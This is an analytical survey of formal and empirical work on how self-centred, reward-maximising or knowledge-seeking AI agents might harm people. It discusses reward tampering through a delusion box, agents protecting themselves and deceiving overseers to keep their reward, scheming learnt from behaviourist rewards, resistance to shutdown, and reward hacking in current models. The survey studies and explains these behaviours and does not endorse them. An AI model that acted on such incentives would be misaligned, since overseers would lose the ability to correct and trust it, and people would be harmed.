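A slight concern for others protects them only if the agent treats their first few units as far more important than its own last few. The logarithm guarantees this because it gives a score of minus infinity to leaving them with nothing. Even so, an agent that gives others a weight of 0.1 in this way leaves them only 10 units, and if they need 15 to stay alive, they will die.

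### When the objective leaves something out

An agent can strip people of what they value without being self-centred. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but every feature uses up limited resources. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level (Theorem 1). If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources for something its objective mentions, so it would not have settled.

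The lowest possible level might be tolerable, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply disaster. Theorem 2 concerns worlds in which pushing things too far in any direction is either physically impossible or bad for the person. In these worlds, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it if at least one feature missing from the objective can fall far enough. This holds for any fixed objective that leaves something out, as long as the robot optimises it fully and nobody interferes.

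Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest with 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is not catastrophic, because in this example pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. They also found that utility rises at first and falls later, so the designer's early results would look encouraging.

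A self-centred objective is an extreme case of an incomplete one, since it leaves out everything that other people value for themselves. But the proofs hold regardless of whose quantity the robot maximises, so the theorems support the claim that premise 3, the lack of any weight on others, causes much of the harm even without premise 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every feature omitted from its objective exactly as it found it. Any gain in its score can then be a gain for the person, but it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of features constant. In the second, the person revises the objective at regular intervals or switches the robot off. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. If it lowers the omitted features only to raise its score, the person can make steady progress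 by repeatedly naming the features that matter most at the time. This requires a robot that changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions. An agent that protects its own goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, would have a reason to obstruct them.

Designers can also go wrong by rewarding the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that attach even a small reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose designers want an agent that runs a fund to build clinics, and they give it 100 points for each clinic and 5 points for each day the fund holds a large balance. If building a clinic empties the account and it takes 1,000 days to save up again, building earns about 0.1 points a day on average, while holding the money earns 5, so the agent never builds a clinic. A designer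 with an entirely public-spirited aim could therefore create an agent that hoards money.

### Two agents in a maze

Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself will also have reason to take it away from others. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explored a version of this question in simulation, using the measure of POWER from the theorems about single agents. They trained an agent, H, representing a human, alone in a 31-cell maze, using many randomly drawn reward functions. They then froze what H had learned and trained a second agent, A, representing a powerful AI, against it. They drew A's rewards independently of H's, so the two agents' goals were unrelated.

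The experiment compared the two agents' POWER across all 961 possible pairs of positions. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation was −0.54 when both agents cared mainly about the next few steps (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 when they were far-sighted (γ = 0.99). An earlier experiment in the same series, on a grid of nine cells, found a correlation of about −0.5 for agents with unrelated goals. When the two agents had identical rewards, like two copies of a paperclip maximiser, their POWER was identical everywhere. The correlation in POWER reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2.

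Harris and simonsdsuo then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This made the conflict slightly milder for short-sighted agents (−0.45), because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents (also −0.45). A now had the most POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to trap it. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

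The simulation shows that agents with unrelated goals can be rivals, but it is weaker evidence about self-centred agents. Each agent's reward usually depends on the other's position as well as its own, so the two can clash even when they can walk through each other. An agent rewarded only for its own position would have no reason to trap H unless H got in its way. H is also defenceless by design, because it learned to navigate the maze before A existed and can't adapt, retaliate or make a deal. The experiment therefore assumes something close to premise 5.

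### Settling or fighting

When others can resist, an agent may do better by settling than by trying to take everything. Suppose they offer it 60 of the 100 units, and it can accept or fight. If it fights, it gets all 100 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. An agent that gets utility *x* from *x* units values the fight at 100*p*, so it fights if *p* exceeds 0.6. An agent that gets utility √*x* values the settlement at about 7.75 and the fight at 10*p*, so it fights only if *p* exceeds about 0.77. Both agents would take everything if nobody could stop them, but at *p* = 0.7 the first fights and the second accepts the offer.

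The table adds two more utilities and shows what happens if the winner gets a million units, as it might if victory opened up the rest of the solar system.

| Utility | Fights for 100 units if *p* exceeds | Fights for 1,000,000 units if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.6 | 0.00006 |
| √*x* | 0.77 | 0.0077 |
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| log *x* | Never, if it could lose | Never, if it could lose |

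All four objectives are open-ended and entirely self-centred, but with a million units at stake, one agent would gamble with a less than one in ten thousand chance of winning, while another would need a chance of at least 98 per cent. The argument's claim that the objective hardly matters is therefore much more plausible for an agent that is certain to win than for one that might lose.

The quantity that the objective counts also matters, because the table is about resources and the objective is usually about something else. Suppose each doubling of a machine's computing power adds the same amount to its knowledge. A machine that maximises knowledge then has logarithmic utility in computing power and will be very reluctant to gamble with what it has. A machine that maximises paperclips, and gets the same number from every tonne of steel, has linear utility in steel and will gamble readily.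 In a balanced contest, people might well prefer to face the machine that maximises knowledge.

### Partners or raw material

A common objection to the argument is that selfish machines would cooperate, as selfish people do every day. A baker needn't love his customers to sell them bread. The theory of comparative advantage holds that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an agent can write 100 pages of research in an hour or make 50 deliveries, and a courier can write 1 page or make 5 deliveries. To make one delivery, the agent gives up 2 pages of research and the courier gives up only a fifth of a page. If the agent gives the courier 1 page per delivery, the courier gets 5 pages an hour instead of 1. The agent gives up 5 pages for deliveries that would have taken it the time to write 10, so it gains as well.

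Where people are useful, even an agent that gives them no weight has a reason to look after them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case. It assumes that a higher level of any feature always uses up resources, so the robot can never produce more by keeping people healthy or content.

Comparative advantage only compares trading with not trading, but an agent that could rob the courier has a third option. Suppose the food, land and electricity that support him for an hour could instead run the agent's computers for an extra six minutes. The agent could then produce 10 more pages by taking those resources, twice what it gains by trading with him.

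Defenders of the trade argument can reply that, in a repeated game, an agent that robs its partner today loses the gains from all later deals. Suppose trade is worth 5 units a year, and a robbery brings in 60 units once and ends the trade for good. With a discount factor of γ per year, the trade is worth 5/(1 − γ) in total, which is 50 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.95, so only the more patient agent keeps trading. But if the agent can steal something that goes on producing, such as a power station that yields 6 units a year, even a patient agent gains by stealing, because 6 units a year is more than 5 at any discount factor. Only the risk of failure might then hold it back. If a failed robbery leaves it with nothing, a risk-neutral agent attempts one only when its chance of success is above 5/6.

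Some proposals would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and enforce them in court, on the grounds that an agent with no legal way to keep anything has little to lose by fighting. In the model above, if a linear agent gets only 5 units from peace instead of 60, it fights for the 100 whenever *p* exceeds 0.05. Property rights could increase what the agent gets without fighting, and a working legal system could increase its losses if it fights. Both would make the gamble for absolute power that Tarsney describes less tempting.

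The same rights would also let the agent grow stronger. Suppose it accepts 60 units when its chance of winning a fight is 0.5, invests them well, and raises that chance to 0.95. A linear agent will then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 95 units, and a court whose police come from the weaker side can't enforce the old terms. People could avoid a fight by offering better terms each time, but they would end up with 5 units or fewer. They could keep more if fighting were destructive. If a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, the agent could expect only 76 from it, and people could keep as many as 24.

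## When the objective is reward itself

The agents in these bargains wanted resources, and the risks they would take depended on how much they valued an extra unit. An agent that maximises reward instead wants a number to be high. Electricity, steel and people matter to it only because they can affect that number.

### The ideal reward maximiser

The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI acts in steps. At each step it chooses an action, and the world sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which world it is in. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it spreads its belief over every world that a computer could simulate and picks actions that lead to a high expected reward. It discards any program that disagrees with what it has observed so far, and it gives more weight to the remaining programs the shorter they are. It then follows the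 plan π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−|*q*|) × *R*(π, *q*)

The sum runs over every remaining program *q*. The length of *q* in bits is |*q*|, and *R*(π, *q*) is the total reward the plan would earn over a fixed number of future steps if *q* were the real world.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs remain, and one is three bits shorter than the other, so it has eight times the weight. A red lever gives a reward of 10 only in the shorter program's world, and a blue lever gives 50 only in the longer program's world. Red scores 8 × 10 = 80 and blue scores 1 × 50 = 50, so AIXI pulls the red lever. If the blue lever gave 100, AIXI would pull it instead, even though the longer program's world is less likely.

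Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents modelled on AIXI. No real computer could run these agents, but they chose them because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy. Any bad behaviour therefore comes from the agent's objective and not from a lack of skill.

Reward is the plainest self-centred objective, because the agent only has to receive a number. A knowledge maximiser has to find something out, and a wealth maximiser has to hold something that other people recognise as wealth. AIXI's formula doesn't include other agents' rewards, so two copies with separate reward signals would be rivals, like the two machines that each fill their own store with paperclips. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument are therefore true of AIXI by construction. Premise 1 fits less neatly, because each reward in Ring and Orseau's version lies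 between 0 and 1, so an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it can never collect a total of more than 1,000.

Özkural calls almost the same machine "animalist" AI. It maximises its expected future pleasure, and he imagines the simplest designs as ultraintelligent insects, with very narrow motives and enormous ability. He complains that much of the literature assumes such agents because most researchers think AIXI describes any agent perfectly. Real animals also have instincts, empathy and conscience, and he thinks designers could build a well-mannered version, much as people prefer a pet to a wild predator. He objects to treating AIXI as the general case, but doesn't deny that an agent like AIXI would be savage.

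### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave agents of this kind a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a small program for altering whatever comes in. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way a real machine might tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

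The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 for ever by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects from honest work. If honest work earns 0.5 a step, the agent starts cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure; at 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure. These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that, if there is no box, cheating earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum.

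Their goal-seeking agent gets a single point for reaching a goal, and the point loses half its value with every step the agent takes. This goal can be fully satisfied, yet the agent also cheats, because it judges success only by what it observes. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the box could display a convincing success in three, the agent prefers the box once it thinks the chance of this working is above 1/128. Their prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct forecast of its next observation, has the box show it something perfectly predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has chosen for itself.

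The reward-seeker remains more dangerous after cheating than the goal-seeker or the prediction-seeker. Those two have to replace their observations to cheat, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite one number, its reward, and can still observe the world and reason about it. This is why Ring and Orseau think the comparison with human drug use fails.

Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry. Ring and Orseau set the problem out formally, though they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they could not prove all of them. Bill Hibbard observes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments about the three cheating agents are not complete proofs. To avoid the problem, he proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world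 instead of from its raw observations. The child from the first section who wants a room that really is tidy has a utility function of this kind, so she would gain nothing by taping a photograph of a tidy room over her eyes.

So far nothing could hurt the agents, but Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agents' code. In a simple case, the reward-seeker either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report zero. It receives the full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so an optimal reward-seeker behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The result applies to an agent that already knows how its world works, and it depends on the simpleton earning nothing. If the simpleton also set the box to report one, the rewards would be the same whether or not the code was replaced.

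Whether a reward maximiser tries to survive also depends on the scale its designers choose for its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that an agent like AIXI avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0. In the model, death brings an implicit reward of zero for ever, which is the worst possible outcome on the first scale and the best on the second. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it makes an agent that avoided death seek it.

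### Why a satisfied agent would not retire

An agent that has set its reward to the maximum seems to have nothing left to do. It might keep receiving that reward and do nothing else, which would make it useless but harmless.

An agent that seeks reward itself also wants to keep receiving it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a simple system trained by reward to a bear that does a trick to get a fish. A smarter system might see that it could change the memory location where its reward is stored. It would also see that people would notice the change and reverse it, so it would have a reason to protect itself and deceive them even before it tampered with anything. It might pursue the reward its designers offer only to avoid suspicion, so they could learn little from its good behaviour in tests.

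Suppose an agent cares about the next 100 years and now receives full reward, but each year risks losing it permanently. The table shows how many years of full reward it can expect. In the last column, the agent can gamble on complete control, which brings all 100 years if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Yearly risk of losing the reward | Expected years of full reward | Gambles if its chance of success exceeds |
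|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 10% |
| 1% | 63.4 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 95.2 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5 | 99.5% |

Cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds about 32 years, and cutting it further to 0.01 per cent adds about four more. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a pure reward maximiser keeps adding guards and spare generators as long as they make its reward even slightly safer. The machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips does so for the same reason.

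The last column is more encouraging, because an agent that is already almost sure of its reward has very little to gain from a fight, as in Tarsney's gamble for absolute power. An agent is most likely to attack when its overseers might cut off its reward at any moment. Being able to switch a machine off is a sensible precaution against a weak reward maximiser, but it gives one with a fair chance of winning a reason to attack.

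### The case for intervention

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turn this worry into an explicit argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, starting from an ambiguity in the agent's evidence. Suppose an operator watches a machine work and types in a score, which a computer stores and passes on as the reward. The machine could equally conclude that its reward is whatever score the operator gives or whatever number the computer has stored. As long as nobody interferes with the computer, both hypotheses fit every reward the machine has received.

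Their argument needs six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it brings, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to believe.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
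5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to experiment. It can arrange once for the stored number to be 1 when the operator's score is 0, and see which reward it receives. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, 1,000 steps remain, and the agent gives the stored-number hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. The agent loses at most 0.6 by running the test. If the hypothesis is true, it can collect 0.4 more on each of the remaining 999 steps, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40. A sensible agent therefore runs the test, even though it thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

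Under the last two assumptions, interference leads to conflict with people. More energy can always make the reward a little more secure, so the agent would take even the last of it, though people need energy too. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

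Cohen accepts that Assumption 3 could fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. Such an agent can explain all its rewards with a world that consists of a chessboard, whereas the rival explanation needs a planet, a computer and a memory cell. AIXI's formula would give the rival explanation far less weight because that explanation takes many more bits to write down. Cohen expects this bias against the rival to be weaker in agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a detailed model of that world anyway.

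Assumption 6 is the argument's fifth premise in another form, and if it fails, the gamble in the table applies.

### Agents that look only a little way ahead

Testing the two hypotheses is worthwhile because the agent has so many steps left to use what it learns. With only two steps left, the expected gain is 0.04, far below the loss of 0.6 from running the test, so the agent keeps working honestly. Discounting future reward has a similar effect. At γ = 0.9, all future steps together are worth nine present ones and the expected gain is 0.36, so the agent doesn't run the test. At γ = 0.99, the expected gain is nearly 4, so it does.

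*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which Cohen co-wrote, describes BoMAI, an agent sealed in a box with its operator for the length of each episode. It chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Power over the outside world can't help it, because nothing it sets in motion outside can raise that reward before the episode ends. An ordinary reward-learning agent, by contrast, has a reason to gain arbitrary power if it can use that power to control its reward.

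The design still has to deal with false beliefs, because BoMAI doesn't begin with an accurate picture of its situation. It might suspect that if it tricked the operator into starting some process after leaving the room, that process would later change a certain memory cell and so produce the maximum reward. Past episodes can't refute this, since nobody has tried it. The word "asymptotically" is in the title because the agent has to learn that such ideas are false.

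Short horizons also make an agent less useful. An agent that cares only about today's reward has no reason to lay foundations for a building that will earn its reward next year. Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods. A short horizon also doesn't prevent cheating that brings immediate reward, since an agent that can rewrite its score within the episode still has a strong incentive to do so.

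### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants it?

AIXI pursues reward because its formula specifies that goal. Engineers train a modern neural network by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting its connections so that whatever produced a high score becomes more likely. They don't write a formula like AIXI's into it. *Two notions of a goal* reports that Alex Turner, whose work includes the theorems on power, has argued that the trained system therefore doesn't optimise reward.

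Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, which need not be about reward. Suppose the child tidies her room because she dislikes treading on toys, and then gets a star. The star strengthens her habit of picking up toys. After a year she may care a lot about a clear floor and very little about stars. If she then found a sheet of stars in a drawer, she might leave it alone, particularly if she realised that taking them would turn her into someone who no longer tidied. In this case goal preservation, one of the dangers on Bostrom's list, would keep her from taking the stars.

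Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek it. He compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though most people don't make that their aim in life. Training selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for the desire for reward. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but denies that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve.

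According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Cohen's reply concerns tasks that force an agent to investigate its reward. One example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to treat the reward as evidence of what counts as success, find out what causes it, and then bring those causes about. Someone might object that the agent does this because it enjoys winning. Cohen answers that its deeper motive hardly matters, since an agent trying to raise its reward behaves in much the same way whatever the reason. This answer works for the game itself, but it doesn't settle what happens when the agent can get the score without winning, because an agent that enjoys winning would turn that down.

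Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He still predicts that standard training will not produce such an agent spontaneously, and a great deal of cheating is compatible with that prediction. He has, however, given up one of his reasons for it. In 2022 he thought a system would acquire other motives long before it had any idea of reward. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, and about machines that pursue them, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

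Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why the dispute over what will motivate powerful AI systems is so hard to settle. Some people expect these systems to pursue reward for its own sake, some expect a mix of motives that depend on context, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these would lead to behaviour that scores well in training, so high scores alone don't reveal which motives a system has.

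Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Reward Function Design* that in a common type of system that plans ahead, the agent judges a plan using a learned estimate of its value, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the estimate closer to the true reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which inventive plans create. The agent may then pursue something that is neither the reward nor what its designers wanted.

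In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a large class of reward functions will eventually lead to systems that pretend to be docile while looking for chances to behave very badly. He calls these reward functions "behaviorist" because they depend only on what the agent outwardly does and not on what it is thinking, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. He puts almost every reward function in the literature in this class.

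Suppose a system has ten opportunities to lie. Each lie gains it 1 point, but its overseers would catch eight of the ten and deduct 5 points for each. A system that never lies scores 0. One that always lies scores 10 − 40 = −30, so training quickly eliminates that behaviour. A system that tells only the two lies nobody would catch scores 2, so training favours it over the honest one. This can happen even if the system doesn't care about reward, as long as it becomes good at telling when someone is checking.

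Byrnes mainly has in mind future AI that learns in a brain-like way. He thinks the argument applies equally well to language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning and not from the human text they were first trained on. If most of a model's ability comes from imitating that text, the pressure he describes shapes less of the final system. If overseers catch all ten lies, the selective liar has no advantage, so the argument gets stronger as models do more work that people find hard to check.

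### What current systems do

Current AI systems cheat to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program, training on the data meant for the final test, and playing down problems in their own work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation.

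A correct reward function may not prevent reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that a team under Pin-Yu Chen found that models can exploit loopholes in the training environment itself, such as hidden correlations that reveal the answer. This is more like a student noticing that the longest answer is always right than one breaking into the school to change the marks.

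Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for both kinds of cheating, but only breaking into the school resembles the delusion box. A program that prints the expected answers leaves the scoring system untouched and gets its marks by doing the task in a way the designers failed to rule out. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers tried to lead a model step by step from mild cheating to rewriting its own reward function. The model did so, but in fewer than one trial in 500. This is evidence that tampering can grow out of milder cheating, but also that a model able to tamper usually doesn't, whereas AIXI would tamper whenever it expected to gain from it.

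A model's motive is harder to observe than its actions. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may want the reward, may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or may be copying the way people write about AI. To tell these apart, researchers would have to offer models the choice in Turner's definition across many kinds of task and see whether they keep taking the reward when the task is left undone.

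Even a model that does want reward may not want it in the way AIXI does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode. Such a model would fake a test result, but it would have no reason to spend years quietly gathering power unless that power increased its reward for the current episode. The article warns that similar motives carry different risks. For example, a model that wants its behaviour to survive future training has a reason to plan much further ahead.

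The cheating seen so far mostly leaves people with a faulty program or an inflated test score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal reason to think that the damage could grow as agents become more capable. In the paper's model, the designers' true reward function is too complicated to write down, so they give the agent a proxy that carries some information about it. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of that information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and people would do better if it ignored the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, there is always some proxy that makes it an improvement on the present. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, but not that engineers will find it or know when the agent has become too capable for it.

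Many deployed language models also differ from AIXI in having no reward to protect. AIXI receives a reward at every step, whereas these models stop learning before release and receive none afterwards. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts them with continual learners such as people, whose motives keep changing while they act. A machine that kept learning from reward after release would be in the position Ring and Orseau describe. It would still receive a reward signal and, if it cared about that signal, would have a reason to stop anyone from cutting it off.

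## When the objective is knowledge

A reward maximiser depends on a signal that someone else can cut off. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no such signal. He objected that AIXI, a reward maximiser, isn't fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its tasks by giving it rewards. His agent's only goal is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, it assigns probabilities to many possible worlds and plans ahead. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) says that programming one kind of agent instead of the other requires changing only the utility function.

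### Surprise and noise

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents look for surprises. If an agent gives an observation *e* the probability ξ(*e*), seeing it is worth −log₂ ξ(*e*) bits. An observation with probability 1/2 is worth 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 is worth 10. The average score over everything the agent might see is the entropy of its forecast, a measure of uncertainty, so researchers call the agent entropy-seeking.

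This works in a world without chance, where the agent can be surprised only by what it hasn't yet learnt. In a world with real randomness, the agent can get stuck. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, gives the example of a detuned television. If the screen shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step, every look is worth 8 bits, and the agent never gets better at predicting the next pattern. Settling a yes-or-no question is worth 1 bit at most, and only once, so the agent watches the television for ever. In grid simulations where a single square produces random observations, entropy-seeking agents stay on that square and neglect the rest of the grid.

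Such an agent would not be obviously dangerous, at least until somebody tried to unplug the television. It would then have the same reason to resist as an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum.

### Information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that doesn't count noise as information. It scores how much an observation changes its beliefs, not how surprising the observation is. Let *w*(ν) be the probability that the agent gives to a hypothesis ν about its world. (This *w* has nothing to do with the weight on other people's welfare.) Its uncertainty is

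Ent(*w*) = −Σ *w*(ν) log₂ *w*(ν)

and the information gain from an observation is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it:

IG(*e*) = Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w* | *e*)

The agent doesn't know in advance what it will see, so it maximises the expected gain. *AIXIjs* derives an equivalent formula for this:

E[IG] = Σ *w*(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ), where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(*e*) log₂(ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*))

The first sum runs over hypotheses and the second over observations. The probability of *e* if ν is true is ν(*e*), and ξ(*e*) is the average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses, weighted by how much the agent believes each one. An experiment is informative if the hypotheses disagree about its result. Every hypothesis gives each pattern on the television a probability of 1/256, so the average is also 1/256. Every logarithm is then log₂ 1 = 0, so the television's value is zero.

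Now take a chemical that is either poisonous to people or harmless, and an agent that thinks the two equally likely. Adding the chemical to a town's drinking water would settle the question. Each hypothesis is certain of its own result, whereas the agent's average forecast gives each result 1/2, so the expected gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A test on cells in a dish gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Its expected gain is

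0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

An agent with time for only one experiment poisons the water supply. Nothing in the formula refers to the people who drink it.

The choice is less clear for an agent with more time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the agent a fixed lifetime and has it maximise the total information it receives in that time. Gains from successive observations add up to the total fall in uncertainty, so no series of tests on the chemical can yield more than 1 bit on average. If the errors in the cell tests are independent, two tests yield about 0.46 bits, ten yield 0.93 and twenty yield more than 0.99. An agent with twenty steps left and no other questions to answer would therefore gain less than a hundredth of a bit more by poisoning the town than by running twenty tests.

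But a curious agent usually has other questions. If it could settle a different one at each of the remaining nineteen steps, it would forgo about 19 bits by using the careful method. The town is in danger mainly because the agent is in a hurry to get to its many other questions.

### Would it be wise, or just full of facts?

Özkural's candidate objectives include maximising wisdom and maximising intelligence. He refers readers to Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent for the wisdom objective. He expects a wisdom-maximising machine to conduct ruthless experiments on people, build particle accelerators out of black holes and try to create pocket universes.

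The formula for information gain supports Özkural's claim that the agent would be ruthless, but gives less support to the idea that it would be wise. Identifying the correct law of physics among eight equally likely candidates yields 3 bits. Learning the colours of a thousand pebbles, each equally likely to be black or white, yields 1,000 bits. If both investigations take the same time, the agent chooses to examine the pebbles. This resembles Özkural's "infovore", which digitises whole stellar systems for its archive. He says this outcome depends on the goal's mathematical definition, and information gain makes it fairly likely.

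Özkural also expects curious machines to consume matter and energy, but this doesn't follow from the definition. *AIXIjs* describes the standard set-up as dualistic, meaning that the agent is outside the world it studies, so its memory takes up no space and its calculations use no electricity. A real machine would have to store the colours of the pebbles somewhere, so it would have the ordinary instrumental reasons to acquire more hardware, and with it more matter and energy.

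As a model of the machine that maximises intelligence, Özkural cites Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. That agent uses the delusion box to make its own observations predictable, so it has no need to spread across the solar system, except perhaps to protect the box. Özkural seems to have something broader in mind, since he says that the most valuable information consists of general theories that improve predictions on many tasks. A machine whose objective was to be *able* to predict as much as possible could always use more computers. But the formal model he cites covers only a different objective, which is to be right about whatever happens next.

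### An appetite that runs down

Unlike money, knowledge may come in a limited supply. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent has only a finite amount of information to gain if its prior has finite entropy. The prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it observes anything. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to learn at most 10 bits in its lifetime. If it starts with infinitely many hypotheses, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the limit is only 2 bits.

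Premise 1 of the argument is therefore true of this agent only in a weak sense. Its objective is like the utility *q*/(1 + *q*), which keeps rising but never passes a ceiling. If its class of hypotheses is rich enough, the agent can't reach the ceiling. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can rule this out by waiting until Wednesday, but then it faces the same hypothesis about the following Tuesday.

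A limit on how much the agent can learn reduces some dangers. Near the end of its investigations, the knowledge seeker has little to gain from conflict, like a reward maximiser that is almost sure of its reward. It also has less to protect, because a bit it learnt last year counts in full even if it stops running tomorrow, whereas a reward maximiser needs the reward to keep arriving. Once the knowledge seeker has almost nothing left to learn, it has almost no reason to resist being switched off.

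This limit on how much the agent can learn does little to help people in the meantime. A prior with finite entropy can still have a billion billion bits of it, and the agent may find many of those bits in places where people live. The limit also exists only if the designers give the agent a prior with finite entropy, as Cohen and colleagues deliberately do.

### The agent that tries everything

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a different kind of curious agent, one that seeks reward and explores because it doesn't yet know where the best rewards are. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that, in any world a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best achievable from its current position. An agent that has fallen down a well can still meet this standard, because its reward is compared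 only with what is achievable from the bottom of the well.

The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which is that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings its expected future reward close to what it would be with maximum reward at every step, and keeps it there. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

An event is anything that is either true or false of the agent's complete history of actions, observations and rewards. It stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would have at least a certain chance of causing it. If the agent stops meeting such situations, the event becomes inaccessible.

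The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent has pulled a certain lever fifty times, got nothing, and resolved never to pull it again. Its experience is equally consistent with a world in which the fifty-first pull brings maximum reward for ever. The agent must eventually do well in that world too, so it can't give up on the lever. After the fifty-first pull, the same reasoning applies to the fifty-second. The assumption rules out the case in which the agent already has nearly maximal rewards and so has nothing to gain from another pull.

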